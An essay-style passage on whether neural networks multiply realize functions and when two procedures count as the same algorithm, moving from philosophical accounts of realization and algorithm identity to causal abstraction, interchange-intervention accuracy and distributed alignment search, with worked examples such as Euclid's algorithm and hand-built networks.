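Aizawa and Gillett require much less. On their account, the properties of a thing's parts realize a property of the whole when they jointly give the whole the powers that define that property. According to Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, a property has more than one realization when one set of lower-level properties produces it in one case and a different set, at the same scientific level, produces it in another. The two sets need not work in different ways.

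Aizawa's simplest example is a molecule whose electric charge is evenly balanced between its two ends. Hydrogen and oxygen molecules both have this balance because, in each molecule, the two atoms attract electrons equally strongly. But oxygen atoms attract electrons more strongly than hydrogen atoms do, so two different sets of atomic properties realize the same balance.

Aluminium and steel corkscrews are therefore two realizations, because the atoms of each metal contribute to pulling corks and have different properties. But Gillett counts only one realization when he imagines two aluminium corkscrews, one with a trace element that gives it a yellow tinge and doesn't contribute to its rigidity. Polger and Shapiro had accused Aizawa and Gillett of accepting "as little as a difference of a single molecule", and Aizawa answers that a difference matters only if it contributes to the powers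 in question.

The disagreement about metals comes from a disagreement about where to look for realizers. Gillett says that Shapiro assumes a "flat" view, on which the realizing properties belong to the same object as the property they realize. On that view, we would look no further than the corkscrew's own rigidity, which is the same in both metals. Gillett's "dimensioned" view allows the realizers to be properties of the parts, such as the atoms. This view fits neural networks naturally, since weights belong to individual connections and the input-output function belongs to the whole network.

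The account's main test case is human colour vision. A red-sensitive pigment in the eye comes in two forms that differ in one amino acid and absorb light slightly differently. Men with either form can pass the Ishihara test, in which people pick out numerals on coloured plates, and so count as having normal colour vision. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that normal colour vision has different realizers in different people. But a more sensitive colour-matching test distinguishes the two groups, and Strappini and colleagues argue that even slight differences in what people perceive would rule out multiple realization.

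Aizawa replies that the property in question is the one the Ishihara test detects, and that people can share it despite finer differences. He also gives an example that doesn't depend on this, the protein transducin, which acts after the pigment has absorbed the light. He argues that mutations in transducin probably change its properties but wouldn't change which colours a person can tell apart. This avoids Strappini and colleagues' objection, although the claim about the mutations is an inference rather than a measurement. But it wouldn't persuade Shapiro, who could say that a difference with no effect on colour vision is like the difference between steel and aluminium.

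Polger and Shapiro also complain of an "undesirable profligacy" of realizations. Aizawa answers that something can be widespread without being trivial, as sexual reproduction is. He adds that claims of multiple realization always concern a particular level. A psychological property might have many realizers at the level of fundamental particles but only one at the level of physiology. This is a good reply, but it makes a claim of multiple realization rather uninformative unless the level is specified, since separately trained networks will nearly always be different realizations at the level of weights.

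### Differences that cancel out

Aizawa has a further argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as an answer to Shapiro's dilemma. Sometimes several properties jointly produce a result, and a change in one of them makes up for a change in another. He calls these *compensatory differences*. The electrical resistance of a wire, for example, depends on its material, length and cross-sectional area:

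resistance = resistivity × length ÷ area

If we double both the length and the cross-sectional area of a wire, its resistance stays the same. Both changes are causally relevant, since either one alone would have altered the resistance. The two resistances are exactly equal, so the example doesn't rely on counting roughly similar values as the same.

The rescaled network works in the same way. If we doubled only the weights into its hidden layer, it would output 10 for the inputs 3 and 5. Halving the weights out of the layer brings the output back to 5. The same rescaling works on larger networks if every hidden neuron in the layer applies the max(0, …) rule and we also double any constants added inside the layer. With other activation functions, the two changes may not cancel.

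The original and rescaled networks have the same outputs for all inputs, and disabling corresponding neurons affects them identically. They are a counterexample to the idea that realizers with different causally relevant properties can have little in common. But they give multiple realization only weak support, because the product of the weights into a hidden neuron and the weight out of it determines its effect on the output, and these products are the same in both networks.

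Polger and Shapiro could therefore say that the two networks differ in their individual weights but are alike because of the products of those weights. The rescaled network then fails their requirement that the factors separating the networks also explain why they are grouped together. One could reasonably object that the individual weights do explain the grouping, since changing any one of them changes the output. Even then, the difference is more like a slightly longer minute hand than a quartz crystal. We could have multiplied by 1.01 or 300 instead of 2, and it would be odd to count each choice as a new way of finding the larger number.

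The scale does matter for some purposes. Adding 1 to the activation of the neuron that carries x raises the original network's output by 1 but the rescaled network's by only ½. If we trained both further with the same step size, their weights would also change by different amounts. A researcher studying either effect has good reason to distinguish the networks.

### Deep networks and human capacities

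The philosophical debate about multiple realization began with minds, and trained networks may now offer new examples. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) call deep networks the most plausible artificial realizations so far of sophisticated cognitive functions. Like Aizawa and Gillett, they argue that multiple realization would not allow psychologists to ignore the brain, and extend the point to artificial networks.

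They illustrate this with chess, which people can play with carved pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about chess from what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching could learn a lot from noticing that the front-row pieces all have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. This clue is useful even though coconuts might not provide it.

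McGrath and Russin direct this argument at Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who suggested in 1988 that neural networks might merely implement the symbolic processes that psychologists had already described. McGrath and Russin distinguish two senses of "implement". In the strict sense, a theorist specifies every step before finding physical states that correspond to the steps. In the loose sense, the theorist starts with something vague, such as the ability to combine words by grammatical rules, and a network that has this ability may reveal how the ability works. They argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn used the loose sense to classify networks as implementations and the strict sense to dismiss them as uninformative.

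They also raise a new objection to Bechtel and Mundale's grain argument. To say that a person and a neural network share a brain state, we would have to define brain areas entirely by what they do, so a "prefrontal cortex" could be made of silicon. Mental states would still be brain states, but only because brain states had been redefined as the abstract functional states that Putnam originally proposed.

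McGrath and Russin don't claim to have shown that any particular network realizes a human capacity, and leave this to more technical work. Polger and Shapiro's conditions indicate what that work would involve. It is easy to find a classification that separates silicon chips from neurons, but harder to show that a person and a network have the same capacity and that the differences between them are in how each exercises it.

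### Verdicts on the networks

Applied to the small networks, each compared with the original, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Reordered | Rescaled | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro's causally relevant properties | One realization | One, if the relevant properties are products of weights | Two |
| Polger and Shapiro's conditions | One | One, on the most natural reading | Two |
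| Aizawa and Gillett's account | One | Two, at the level of weights | Two |

Aizawa and Gillett's account treats the reordered network as the same realization. Reordering changes only the order in which we list the neurons, not the neurons themselves or the connections between them. A computer might store the two versions at different memory addresses, but that is a difference at the level of hardware. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, so a criterion that counted each as a separate realization would be useless for comparing networks.

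The disagreement about the rescaled network mostly disappears once we state the level of description. The original and rescaled networks are two realizations if we compare individual weights, but one if we compare what the neurons contribute to the output. Anyone asking about algorithms is more likely to care about the contributions.

By all the criteria, the original and restructured networks are two realizations of finding the larger number, but that doesn't make them two algorithms. We could describe both as comparing the numbers and using the result to correct a running total. Whether this description is detailed enough to identify an algorithm depends on which intermediate steps an algorithm has to specify.

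## What makes two procedures the same algorithm

Computer scientists and logicians have worked for decades on which steps an algorithm has to specify. Moschovakis points out in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms* that they still have no generally accepted, precise definition of an algorithm.

### Between functions and programs

An algorithm is more specific than an input-output function but less specific than a program. Mergesort and quicksort both sort a list, but nobody calls them the same algorithm. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, imagines a professor who teaches a class an algorithm and asks the students to program it. Working independently, they will write many different programs for the same algorithm.

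Yanofsky therefore defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that implement it. This requires a rule for when two programs are "essentially" the same, and he gives three examples of differences that don't matter:

- One program does two unrelated tasks in one order, and the other does them in the opposite order.
- One program runs a loop n times, and the other runs it n − 1 times and then does the same work once more outside the loop.
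- One program does two unrelated tasks in a single loop, and the other gives each task its own loop.

These rules are easy to accept. The first covers a difference much like the one between the original and reordered networks. Yanofsky works out a longer list for a limited class of programs, but he calls the choice of rules subjective and expects other people to choose differently. The strictest choice counts every program as its own algorithm. The loosest counts any two programs with the same results as the same algorithm, which makes an algorithm just an input-output function. Between these extremes, some sets of rules draw finer distinctions than others. In other cases, two sets each group together programs that the other separates, as can happen with mental and neural categories.

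### The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18

The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it, but *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) points out that the algorithm comes in different versions. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Another divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. The last divisor is the answer.

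| Version | Pairs of numbers | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 48, 18 → 30, 18 → 12, 18 → 12, 6 → 6, 6 | Four subtractions |
| Division | 48, 18 → 18, 12 → 12, 6 | Three divisions, with remainders 12, 6 and 0 |

There is a good case for calling these two procedures different algorithms. A child who can subtract but not divide can use only the first. The first can also be far slower. For 1,000 and 1, it needs 999 subtractions, while the second needs one division.

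There is also a good case for calling the subtraction and division versions one algorithm. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, and they usually describe the division version, although Euclid used subtraction. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, and so does subtracting 18 from 48 twice. If we write down the subtraction version's pairs only at the start and whenever one number drops below the other, we get 48 and 18, 12 and 18, then 12 and 6. Apart from the order within pairs, this is the division version's list. The two versions therefore differ only when we describe them in finer detail than this.

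But people sometimes treat procedures as the same algorithm even when their intermediate values differ. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller one. Since 48 is 12 above 36 but only 6 below 54, this version goes straight from 48 and 18 to 18 and 6, and never produces 12. Blass and colleagues say that it is also called the Euclidean algorithm.

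They also describe a procedure that they think uses a different idea. It keeps the two original numbers fixed and tracks one candidate answer. If the candidate fails to divide one of the originals, the remainder becomes the new candidate. For 48 and 18, the candidates are 48, 18, 12 and 6, the same numbers as in the division version, so someone who tested only this pair could easily mistake one procedure for the other. For 50 and 18, however, the division version produces the remainders 14, 4 and 2, while the other procedure produces 14, 8 and 2.

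### Recursive definitions and state machines

Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, identifies algorithms with recursive definitions, which define a procedure partly in terms of itself. His main example is mergesort:

sort(list) = list, if it has at most one item

sort(list) = merge(sort(first half), sort(second half)), otherwise

Here "merge" combines two sorted lists by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. A computer running mergesort must either sort one half first or sort both at once, but the equations don't specify which. Moschovakis argues that the algorithm doesn't either. The equations alone are enough to prove that mergesort needs at most 24 comparisons to sort eight items, whatever the order of work.

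Two of these definitions give the same algorithm if we can turn one into the other by reordering the equations and relabelling the values. If a formula uses a quantity twice, a procedure that computes it twice and one that computes it once and reuses it are different algorithms under this test. Moschovakis calls the second an "optimization" of the first. He accepts that the test draws very fine distinctions and that practical work needs coarser tests.

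Moschovakis also says that an algorithm is relative to a set of "given" operations, which it uses without specifying how they work. The subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm takes subtraction as given, and the division version takes remainders as given. The two versions are different algorithms because their equations differ by more than order and labels.

Yuri Gurevich's *abstract state machines* describe a computation as a series of states and a rule for getting from each state to the next. Two machines are *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm are not equivalent in this sense, because one division can replace several subtractions. Even renaming a variable breaks the equivalence. Gurevich and his co-authors don't claim that the test captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

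Behavioural equivalence does not depend on what happens within a step. Blass and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that contains 63 yes-or-no questions. One program asks six of them, choosing each based on the previous answer. Another looks up all 63 answers and consults an enormous table. If each program does its work in a single step, the two are equivalent. To count them as different, one has to add variables that record which questions each program has asked. The person describing the programs therefore largely determines whether they count as equivalent by choosing what to include in a state, before applying any test.

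Gurevich's theory of step-by-step algorithms also has a gap. According to Börger and Schewe, in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms*, it doesn't cover recursive algorithms such as mergesort, an omission Moschovakis had pointed out.

Translating every procedure into one very simple language can erase the difference we wanted to examine. Blass and colleagues show this with instructions for a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. If the machine writes the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to program division is by repeated subtraction, and the two versions of Euclid's algorithm become the same program. More detail usually separates procedures, but here it merges them because division is no longer a basic operation.

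### Pylyshyn's strong equivalence

Psychologists face an extra difficulty because they can't read a person's program. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, calls a theory *weakly equivalent* to a person if it only reproduces the person's outputs, and *strongly equivalent* if it also describes the algorithm that produces them. A computer that adds in binary may be weakly equivalent to a schoolchild, but it uses basic operations that the child doesn't have. Pylyshyn calls a system's basic operations, together with its ways of storing and retrieving information, its *functional architecture*. We have to know this architecture before we can say what the algorithm's steps are.

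Response times can provide evidence about which algorithm people use. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorized a few letters, then saw a letter and pressed a button to say whether it was one of them. Their response time rose in a straight line with the number of memorized letters, which suggests that they checked the letters one at a time. If they had stopped on finding a match, each extra letter should have added about twice as much time to "no" answers as to "yes" answers. It added the same amount to both, so they apparently went through the whole list even after finding the letter.

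We could time the two versions of Euclid's algorithm in the same way. A machine that takes much longer on 1,000 and 1 than on 1,000 and 500 is probably subtracting. But it could be running the division version with a built-in remainder operation that works by subtraction. We can't tell from timing which description is right unless we already know which operations take one unit of time. Pylyshyn agrees that such assumptions need independent support.

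*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises the more radical objection that timing and similar evidence can help us choose between computational models only if each kind of state in a model corresponds to a kind of brain state. If so, testing for strong equivalence would require a correspondence that multiple realization rules out.

Timing doesn't help with Models A and B, because each does the same amount of arithmetic for every pair of inputs. Researchers can instead read and change the activations directly, which gives them far better evidence than psychologists usually have. But they still can't determine from that evidence which operations to treat as basic.

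The proposals give these verdicts on Euclid's two versions:

| Criterion | What has to match | Subtraction and division |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | Results | One |
| Yanofsky's sets of programs | Programs, apart from differences on an agreed list | Depends on the list |
| Moschovakis's recursive definitions | Equations, apart from order and labels | Two |
| Gurevich's behavioural equivalence | States and the rule for each step | Two |
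| Pylyshyn's strong equivalence | Steps built from the same basic operations | Two, if taking a remainder is a basic operation |

### The argument against a single criterion

The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of "algorithm" that determines exactly when two programs express the same one. Blass and colleagues argue that no such definition is possible. People disagree about cases like Euclid's algorithm, and one person's answer can change with their purpose.

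Suppose a program has to apply one procedure to a long text and a second procedure to the result. It could store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. It could also store almost nothing and rerun the first procedure whenever the second needs another character, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone with a tight limit on time or memory should treat these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of both can treat the difference as an implementation detail.

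Fixing the person and the purpose doesn't solve the problem. A definition of the kind Shore wanted has to be *transitive*, which means that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass and colleagues show how this can fail with two ways of sorting:

1. Quicksort picks an item, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and then does the same within each part. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and inserts each in its place among those already sorted.
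2. In practice, programmers often stop quicksort once a part has M items or fewer, and finish the whole list with insertion sort.
3. Changing M from 10 to 11 is a minor adjustment, and hardly anyone would say that it produces a new algorithm.
4. For a list of 1,000 items, M = 1 is ordinary quicksort, while M = 1,000 leaves all the work to insertion sort.

If every small change preserves the algorithm and sameness is transitive, then quicksort and insertion sort are the same algorithm, which almost nobody would accept. This is the ancient puzzle of the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

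The argument is convincing against a definition that matches ordinary usage in every case. But it doesn't show that quicksort and insertion sort are hard to tell apart, just as the heap puzzle doesn't show that there are no heaps. People can still adopt a sharp criterion for a particular purpose and accept some odd results near the border. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) takes this kind of approach, replacing the search for one correct relation with a family of relations that each capture sameness of algorithm to some degree.

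### Dean's doubts about algorithms as objects

Computer scientists talk about algorithms as if they were objects, naming them, comparing their speeds and proving theorems about them. Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, doubts that we can identify algorithms with mathematical objects in a way that isn't arbitrary.

He compares the problem to a well-known one about numbers. Mathematicians can define 2 as a set with two members or as a set with one member, and arithmetic works equally well either way, so it would be strange to insist that 2 really is one of these sets. Similarly, if we say that Euclid's algorithm is a particular Turing machine, the algorithm acquires an exact number of states and an exact running time. Computer scientists don't attribute these properties to algorithms, though they do attribute a rate at which running time grows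 as the inputs get larger.

That rate alone separates the two versions of Euclid's algorithm. In the worst case, the number of subtractions grows in proportion to the larger number, while the number of divisions grows only with its number of digits. A strict reading of the computer scientists' practice would therefore count two algorithms, although most mathematicians use one name for both.

A more flexible approach, which goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner, is to call two programs the same algorithm if each can simulate the other. They must perform the same "important" computations in the same order, but may differ in the rest. Dean argues that nobody has found a satisfactory general way to decide which computations are important. If every step in one program must match a single step in the other, some programs that plainly implement the same algorithm fail the test. If any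 number of steps in one can match any number in the other, the programs may only need to agree at the start and the end, and then almost any two programs that compute the same function pass.

One compromise is to group the steps into blocks and match the blocks. In Euclid's case, we would group the two subtractions that take 48 down to 12 into one block and match it with the first division. Dean objects that this grouping relies on a prior judgement about which algorithm the programs implement, so it can't define the algorithm. In this example, we know where the block ends because we already regard the subtractions as a way of finding a remainder.

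I think this objection matters more for networks than the question of whether algorithms are objects. Two researchers could compare networks without believing that algorithms exist as separate things, but they would still have to group thousands of small operations into steps. If they choose the groups to fit a favoured algorithm, finding that algorithm afterwards is weak evidence that the network uses it.

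### Basic operations in neural networks

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) leaves the definition of an algorithm open. It notes that people describe computations at many levels of detail, and that we can divide one system into different sets of variables depending on which basic operations we allow. For example, if "take the larger" is a basic operation, the four networks that find the larger of two numbers all perform the same single step. If the basic operations are weighted sums and the max(0, …) rule, the original and restructured networks perform different steps.

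The choice is harder when two architectures provide different operations. An attention layer can multiply one activation by another, because it computes its weights from the input and applies them to other values that also depend on the input. An ordinary neuron with the max(0, …) rule, which engineers call a *ReLU*, multiplies activations only by fixed weights. A layer of ReLUs can still multiply two small whole numbers in a roundabout way. It uses the fact that

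x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) ÷ 4

and that, for a whole number z that isn't negative,

z² = z + 2 × [max(0, z − 1) + max(0, z − 2) + max(0, z − 3) + …]

To multiply 3 by 2, the layer needs the squares of 5 and 1. The formula gives 5 + 2 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 25 for the first and 1 for the second. The difference is 24, and a quarter of that is 6.

This resembles the relation between division and repeated subtraction. If we count multiplication as a basic operation, we can group all these neurons into one multiplying step, and the ReLU layer does the same thing as the attention layer. If we count only sums and thresholds as basic, the ReLU layer follows a different procedure from the attention layer.

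The range of inputs matters too. If the layer's terms stop at max(0, z − 4), it squares whole numbers correctly up to 5 but gives 34 instead of 36 for 6, so it computes 3 × 3 as 8.5. Calling it a multiplier is therefore reasonable only for small whole numbers.

The choice of basic operations also affects the dispute about modular addition. Model A has constant attention weights, so unlike Model B, it can't multiply activations in its attention layer. If we take each architecture's own operations as basic, we can declare the two models different without examining what either of them learned.

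To compare two architectures usefully, researchers need to choose operations that either one could in principle carry out, such as multiplying two values or averaging two points. They can then look for a part of each network that performs the operation.

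## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a network implements an algorithm

Dean objected that grouping a program's operations into steps requires already knowing which algorithm one is looking for. Causal abstraction still uses such a grouping but makes it testable. A researcher changes a value inside the network, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and checks whether the network and the algorithm still agree. If the grouping is wrong, they will often disagree.

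### Causal models and interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard require only that we can write a candidate algorithm as a *causal model*. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that sets the variable's value, usually from the values of other variables.

The running example comes from psychology. A participant sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and decides whether the relation within the first pair also holds within the second. For two triangles and two smiling faces, the answer is yes, because the objects match in both pairs. For a triangle and a square with a smiling face and a frowning one, the answer is also yes, because the objects match in neither pair. For two triangles with a smiling face and a frowning one, the answer is no. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons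 have not. Some psychologists have argued that the task requires a mind that works with symbols, and that neural networks would not generalize correctly.

The obvious procedure is to check each pair and then compare the two results. As a causal model, it has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

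For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, neither pair matches, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C is 1. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. If we hold B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C becomes 0 for the same inputs. A causal model specifies the effects of such interventions, even those that produce states that never occur when the procedure runs normally. Two models with the same input-output function can differ in these effects.

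### When one model abstracts another

Let L be the detailed model, such as a neural network, and H the simpler one, such as the circuit above. To compare them we need two translations. The first, τ, converts a complete state of L into a state of H. The second, ω, converts an intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

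τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state, which includes the intermediate variables as well as the output.

The equation alone allows odd translations. For example, τ could compute the value of B₁ from every neuron in the network. A *constructive abstraction* is an exact transformation that excludes this. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignores any left over. Each group has its own rule for converting its activations into a value of its high-level variable, so B₁'s group alone must determine the value of B₁.

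### A small network that passes

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand that implements the circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output neuron, and every neuron after the inputs applies the max(0, …) rule. Written out as formulas, their weight matrices give this first layer:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

a₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

a₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

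The second layer adds and subtracts these activations:

b₁ = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)

b₂ = max(0, a₃ + a₄ − a₁ − a₂)

b₃ = max(0, a₁ + a₂)

b₄ = max(0, a₃ + a₄)

The output neuron then computes

Y = max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 0.99b₃ − 0.99b₄)

The paper prints the last two weights without minus signs, but they must be negative, because with +0.99 the network would get 1, 0, 1, 0 wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) works through a larger version of the network in detail and includes the minus signs.

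At most one of a₁ and a₂ is positive, and together they add up to the distance between x₁ and x₂, which we can call p. The other two neurons do the same for x₃ and x₄, whose distance is q. The second layer therefore holds max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the formula for the output becomes

Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

The network answers 1 if Y is 0, and it answers 0 if Y is positive. If both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is Y. If neither matches, the negative terms outweigh the rest and Y is also 0. If exactly one pair matches, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. With weights of −1 instead of −0.99, Y would be 0 in this case too, and the network would answer 1 for every input.

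| Inputs | First layer | Second layer | Y | Answer | B₁, B₂, C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first two neurons of the first layer form the group for B₁, which is 1 when their activations are equal and 0 otherwise. The next two neurons form the group for B₂ in the same way. Y corresponds to C, and the second hidden layer is not assigned to any variable.

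For an intervention, we run the network on a *base* input, 1, 0, 1, 0, but give the first two neurons the activations they have on a *source* input, 1, 1, 0, 0. This changes them from 1, 0 to 0, 0. The first layer is now 0, 0, 1, 0, the second is 0, 1, 0, 1, and Y is 0.01, so the answer is 0. In the circuit, the matching change sets B₁ to 1 and leaves B₂ at 0, so C is also 0. The network's answer to both original inputs was 1, so the 0 can't have carried over from either run.

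This is an *interchange intervention*. The procedure is activation patching, as in the Paris and Berlin example, but here the researcher uses an algorithm to predict the result of each swap.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Suppose we had matched B₁ with the first neuron alone. Take 1, 0, 1, 0 as the base again and 0, 1, 1, 0 as the source. The first pair doesn't match in either input, so swapping B₁ changes nothing in the circuit, and C stays at 1. But swapping only the first neuron changes the first two activations from 1, 0 to 0, 0, which is the network's code for a matching pair. The grouping fails because the network's answer becomes 0 while the circuit's stays at 1.

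*Interchange-intervention accuracy* measures how often such tests succeed:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output ÷ all swaps tried

The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source. The network and the algorithm agree on all 256 when we match B₁ with the first two neurons, but on only 176 (69%) when we match it with the first neuron alone. The network's ordinary accuracy is 100% either way. Ordinary accuracy is the special case of this measure in which the base and source are always the same input, so the swap does nothing.

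The range of inputs matters here, as it did for the networks that find the larger of two numbers. The hand-built network can also take the inputs 300, 0, 1, 0, for which p is 300 and q is 1. Neither pair matches, so the answer should be 1, but Y is 299 − 297.99 = 1.01 and the network's answer is 0. The network implements the circuit for inputs of 0 and 1, but we can't assume it does so for other numbers without checking.

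### How an abstraction loses detail

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that we can build every grouping of this kind from the same three operations. We drop some variables, as with the second hidden layer. We combine others into a single variable, as with the first two neurons. Then we merge values of the combined variable, so that 1, 0 and 0, 1 both become "different".

All of these make the description coarser, and the last is the closest to the philosophers' disputes about hunger and pain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect it to the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. A description should be coarse enough to leave out differences that have no effect.

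A high-level description can also lump too much together. One of their own examples is a network that finds the larger of two numbers and has the same design as the restructured network described earlier. They simplify it to an algorithm that checks whether x is at least as large as y, then outputs x if so and y otherwise. An interchange intervention shows that this algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network, although they present it as one.

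With 3 and 5 as the base and 9 and 5 as the source, the swap changes the result of the algorithm's check from "no" to "yes", so its output becomes 3. In the network, the neurons that measure the gap between the numbers change from 0 and 2 to 4 and 0, while the neuron for the sum stays at 8. The output is ½ × (8 + 4 + 0) = 6. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the gap, while the simplified algorithm keeps only which number is larger. An algorithm that keeps the size of the gap, adds it to the sum and halves the result correctly predicts 6.

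The original network, which adds to x the excess of y over x, fails the same test. If the base is 3 and 5 and the source is 1 and 7, the intervention changes the excess from 2 to 6 and the output becomes 9. An algorithm that checks and then chooses would still output 5. We can loosely describe both networks as comparing the numbers, but neither uses a yes-or-no check to pick the larger one.

### Recoding the activations first

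The groups in the hand-built network are easy to find because its designers gave each variable its own neurons. Training seldom produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and it has two hidden neurons with no max(0, …) rule:

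h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The output is 0.08 if both inputs are 1 and negative otherwise, so the network is always right. The algorithm we want to test stores each input in its own variable, then checks whether both are true.

If we match those variables with h₁ and h₂, the test fails. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, swapping the first variable in the algorithm makes both variables true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the same swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94, but the output is −0.26, which means "false".

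The trouble is that each hidden neuron mixes the two inputs. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the pair (h₁, h₂) is the point (x₁, x₂) turned through 20 degrees. If we turn it back, we get new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

We now repeat the swap on y₁. The base has y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, and the source has y₁ = 1, so the swap gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 1. Turning the point forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.08, which means "true", as the algorithm predicts.

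Such an invertible recoding is a *translation*. It loses no information, so the recoded network is the same system under another description. But the recoding changes which interventions are simple. For example, setting y₁ on its own means changing both neurons together.

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. They offer this as a necessary condition and leave open which translations should count.

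In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network counts as implementing any algorithm if there are no limits on the recodings allowed. These recodings are called *alignment maps*. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete until it specifies the class of maps allowed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a definition that refers explicitly to such a class, such as rotations.

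### Searching for the rotation in a trained network

In the "and" network we knew the angle. In a trained network nobody does, and a layer of 16 neurons can rotate in far more ways than a flat plane can. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* to find a suitable rotation automatically:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
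2. For many combinations of base and source inputs, the researcher works out what the algorithm would output after a swap.
3. A program rotates the layer's activations, swaps the assigned coordinates, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network.
4. The program adjusts the rotation little by little so that the network's outputs come closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

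They tried this on networks trained to judge whether two relations are the same. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks reached perfect accuracy on objects that were not in the training data. The table gives each candidate algorithm's best interchange-intervention accuracy in the first hidden layer. Because the answer is yes or no, an alignment that finds nothing useful should score about 0.5.

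| What the algorithm computes before its answer | With rotation | Without rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair matches, and whether the second does | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Only whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Only which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The researchers found that a trained network matched the algorithm psychologists had in mind, but only after they rotated its activations. Anyone who had looked only at neurons or small groups of neurons would have concluded that the algorithm was absent.

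The exact figures call for some caution. Geiger, Wu and colleagues report the best of three searches, and measured accuracy on the same swaps they used to find the rotation. Their search without rotation covered only windows of neighbouring neurons, and its best score for the full algorithm was 0.60. The 0.73 comes from the unrotated alignment closest to the one they had learned, so the window search missed better groupings. Still, the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is large.

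The second algorithm, which checks the first pair and does everything else in a single step, is the full algorithm with B₂ dropped. Any network that implements the full algorithm also implements this one, so the 0.99 score isn't evidence for a rival. The third algorithm is a real rival, and its failure is informative because it also solves the task perfectly.

In the next layer, the best score for the full algorithm was 0.67, and in the last it was 0.53. We would expect this if the network had begun to combine the two results by then.

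Geiger, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the network had computed a relation or was storing the objects to compare later. They searched the coordinates assigned to "the first pair matches" for a part that encoded the first object, and got scores of about 0.51. The coordinates therefore seem to carry the relation without the object's identity.

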